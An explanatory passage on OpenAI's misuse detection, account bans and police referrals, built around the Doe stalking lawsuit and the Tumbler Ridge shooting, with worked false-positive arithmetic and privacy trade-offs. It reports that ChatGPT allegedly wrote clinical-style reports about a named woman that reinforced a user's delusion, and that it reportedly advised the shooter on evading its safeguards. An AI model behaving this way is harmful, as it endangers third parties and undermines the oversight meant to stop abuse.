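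The same theory might explain why OpenAI reversed the ban. One of the man's files discussed "400 million" asphyxiations a night, which a classifier for mass-casualty weapons could easily flag by mistake. If so, whoever reopened the account was right that he wasn't building a weapon. But he was also using the account to write reports about a named woman, and a reviewer who checked only the flagged category would have missed them. This is speculation, since OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained its decision publicly.

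Doe also blames the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI had dropped an earlier rule that the model should reject false premises, and they want the court to forbid clinical-style analyses of identifiable people. A model trained to refuse such requests might never have written the reports, but it might also refuse to help a psychologist assess a patient, or a woman work out whether her partner's behavior is abusive.

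### OpenAI's response and the court order

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint, had suspended the relevant accounts and had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI also said it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That timing is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless the situation OpenAI meant was his release or the coming lawsuit.

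Doe's lawyers asked for an emergency order to keep him off all OpenAI products and make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs by April 17. The order is meant to protect Doe while the case continues and doesn't establish that OpenAI did anything wrong. News outlets don't seem to have reported the outcome of the hearing or any later ruling on her claims.

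The man was not a party to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI invoked his right to free speech, citing a Supreme Court decision against broad bans on using online platforms. The Volokh Conspiracy agrees that the order raises serious First Amendment concerns, but points out that OpenAI could have cut him off voluntarily without raising those concerns. A company that conducts its own review can therefore act faster and with fewer legal obstacles than a court, but the user has less protection if the company is wrong.

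Other people who say ChatGPT users harmed them have sued. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, accuses ChatGPT of helping his estranged wife plan his murder. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue in Doe's case that it could not have known if it received her report, which named the man and described what he was doing.

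### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company finds and handles misuse. OpenAI scans activity with classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. People outside the company can also report a user. Staff may then review the flagged material, and OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account or close it.

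A user who thinks OpenAI has made a wrong decision can appeal and add information. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said in 2025 that its software sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police.

The published description commits OpenAI to very little. It sets no deadlines and doesn't require a second person to approve a reversal. Doe says that OpenAI told her former boyfriend it would consider no further appeals, then restored his account a day later. The description lets a banned user appeal, but not the person who reported him. OpenAI says it will tell people whether it acted on their report "as appropriate", but Doe says she heard nothing after the first reply. OpenAI last updated the page in May 2026, so its staff may have followed a different procedure when she reported him.

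OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. Its headline figures don't include how many users OpenAI reported to the police for threatening violence, so outsiders can't tell from them how often OpenAI makes such reports or how often the police found a real danger.

### Why most flags are mistakes

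People write about violence for many reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions fiction, history, politics and personal experience. Actual plans to hurt someone are rare by comparison.

Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million conversations are abusive. A classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These are the same error rates as in the example near the start of this reference, but abuse is ten times rarer. The classifier flags 950 abusive conversations and 99,990 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A second check, perhaps by a slower and more capable model, keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. A human reader then keeps 90% of the remaining true flags and 5% of the remaining false ones. All these rates are invented.

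| Stage | Abusive conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 855 | About 2,000 | 30% |
| After the human reader | About 770 | About 100 | 88% |

The second check makes human review feasible. At ten minutes per conversation, one person would need about 2,100 working days to read everything the classifier flagged, but only about 60 to read what the second check also flagged. However, the two checks together miss about 230 of the 1,000 abusive conversations, and about 100 innocent people still risk losing their accounts. Actual results would probably be worse, because the figures in the table are accurate only if the two checks make mistakes independently. The second model may wrongly flag a murder scene from a novel for the same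 reason the classifier did.

With these numbers, more than 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would be innocent without the second check. Reviewers would get used to clearing them, so a sensible reviewer might dismiss a flag that later turns out to matter.

A victim's report makes a classifier's flag more reliable because reported accounts are more likely to be abusive in the first place. Suppose one in five accounts reported by a named victim is abusive. Among 1,000 such accounts, the same classifier would flag 190 of the 200 abusive ones and only 8 of the 800 innocent ones, so 96% of its flags would be right. If OpenAI had checked the man's account for harassment after Doe wrote in November, a positive result would have been much stronger evidence than the August flag. Reviewers would still have to read the conversations, because an abuser can also report his victim, and Doe's former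 boyfriend was already describing her as the abuser.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI set a higher threshold for calling the police than for closing an account, because closing an innocent user's account causes some inconvenience, while a police visit can frighten a family or go badly wrong. The company faced criticism for this choice after an attack in Canada.

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and that human reviewers had considered both banning it and reporting it to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI didn't tell the police until after the shooting.

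In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it. Edelson PC represents Doe, so it is hardly neutral, but CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, gives a similar account of the debate. The firm also cites OpenAI's explanation that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

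That worry is reasonable, since many teenagers write violent things and very few attack anyone. But requiring a threat to be imminent works poorly for attacks planned long in advance. Nearly eight months before the shooting, there may have been no imminent plan to find. By the time an attack is imminent, the person may have stopped discussing it with a chatbot, or may be using an account the company doesn't know about.

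Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had software for recognizing banned users who returned, but the company found the account only after the police published her name. The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT, and it may have made her harder to monitor.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can call the police. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

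OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting, but it evidently hadn't applied the new standard to Van Rootselaar's old account in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would now re-examine earlier flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Re-examining old cases could identify people who are still dangerous, but OpenAI would also have to reread the conversations of people who may have done nothing wrong since.

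Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California ruled on December 3 that most of the chat logs should become public on December 8. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The logs should help outsiders assess whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable given what they could read in June 2025. In September, *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on evading its safeguards, and the logs may also show whether it did.

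### The privacy cost of review

The harm-prevention rule forbids surveillance, but OpenAI enforces the ban on harassment partly by scanning users' private conversations. Although OpenAI discloses this monitoring, many users probably don't expect a stranger to read what they type. In the example, human reviewers would open about 2,000 innocent conversations to find 855 abusive ones.

Some of the people most likely to be falsely flagged also have the most to lose from it. A woman whose husband beats her might tell ChatGPT that she sometimes imagines killing him, then ask how to leave safely. If police came to the house while he was there, he could learn that she was planning to go. If she knew this could happen, she might not ask at all. Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police makes such cases more likely, and could give every chatbot company a reason to monitor its users more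 closely.

Stored conversations can also reach people outside the review. Governments made 75 requests for the content of OpenAI users' data in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. Governments made 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. Courts can also order disclosure, as Kahn did for Doe's lawyers. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that protects the privacy of electronic messages, supported keeping the logs sealed. The Canadian Press reports that the judge found OpenAI had failed to show that the law applied to ChatGPT. Another court could decide differently, but for now users can't count on the Act to protect their conversations.

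OpenAI could limit the intrusion with narrower triggers, for example by letting staff open a conversation only if a victim reported it or software found a threat against an identifiable person or a match with a known illegal image. Doe's report would have qualified. But this rule would miss a user who writes about attacking a school without saying which one, and if it were expanded to cover all such conversations, staff would again read those of many of the novelists and worried teenagers.

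Storing conversations for less time would reduce what a hacker or a government could obtain. If OpenAI deleted a cleared conversation after 30 days, a mistaken flag would do less lasting damage to the user's privacy. However, Doe reported her former boyfriend 11 weeks after the August flag, so a strict 30-day limit would have erased that evidence by then. OpenAI could instead delete the conversation and keep a short record of the flag, the decision and the reason for it. A later reviewer would then have seen that his account needed a closer look, without OpenAI keeping everything he had typed.

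Outside auditors could check whether the reviewers get these decisions right. CIPPIC objects that companies decide for themselves whether to report a user, and face no public accountability when they misjudge. Owen and Hayes (2026) argue in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that a planned Canadian law on online harm should cover chatbots. Doe wants the court to order independent monitoring and regular audits of OpenAI. An auditor could take a random sample of bans, reversals and decisions not to call the police, then publish the error rates without naming anyone. The sample would have to include conversations that the software never flagged, so that the auditor could estimate how much abuse the software misses.

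Auditors would also read private conversations, adding to the intrusion that audits are meant to control. Using a small sample with names removed would limit this added intrusion. The auditors should also check which employees opened which conversations, since reviewers could abuse their access, as some police officers abused theirs to Flock's license-plate searches. None of this helps when a provider cannot see its customers' prompts, as was the case for Anthropic at the Pentagon.

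One of Doe's requests, that OpenAI stop reversing safety flags without "documented review and justification", would require almost no extra reading. Under that rule, whoever restored the account in August would have had to write down why, and the employee who received Doe's report in November could have checked whether that reason still held.
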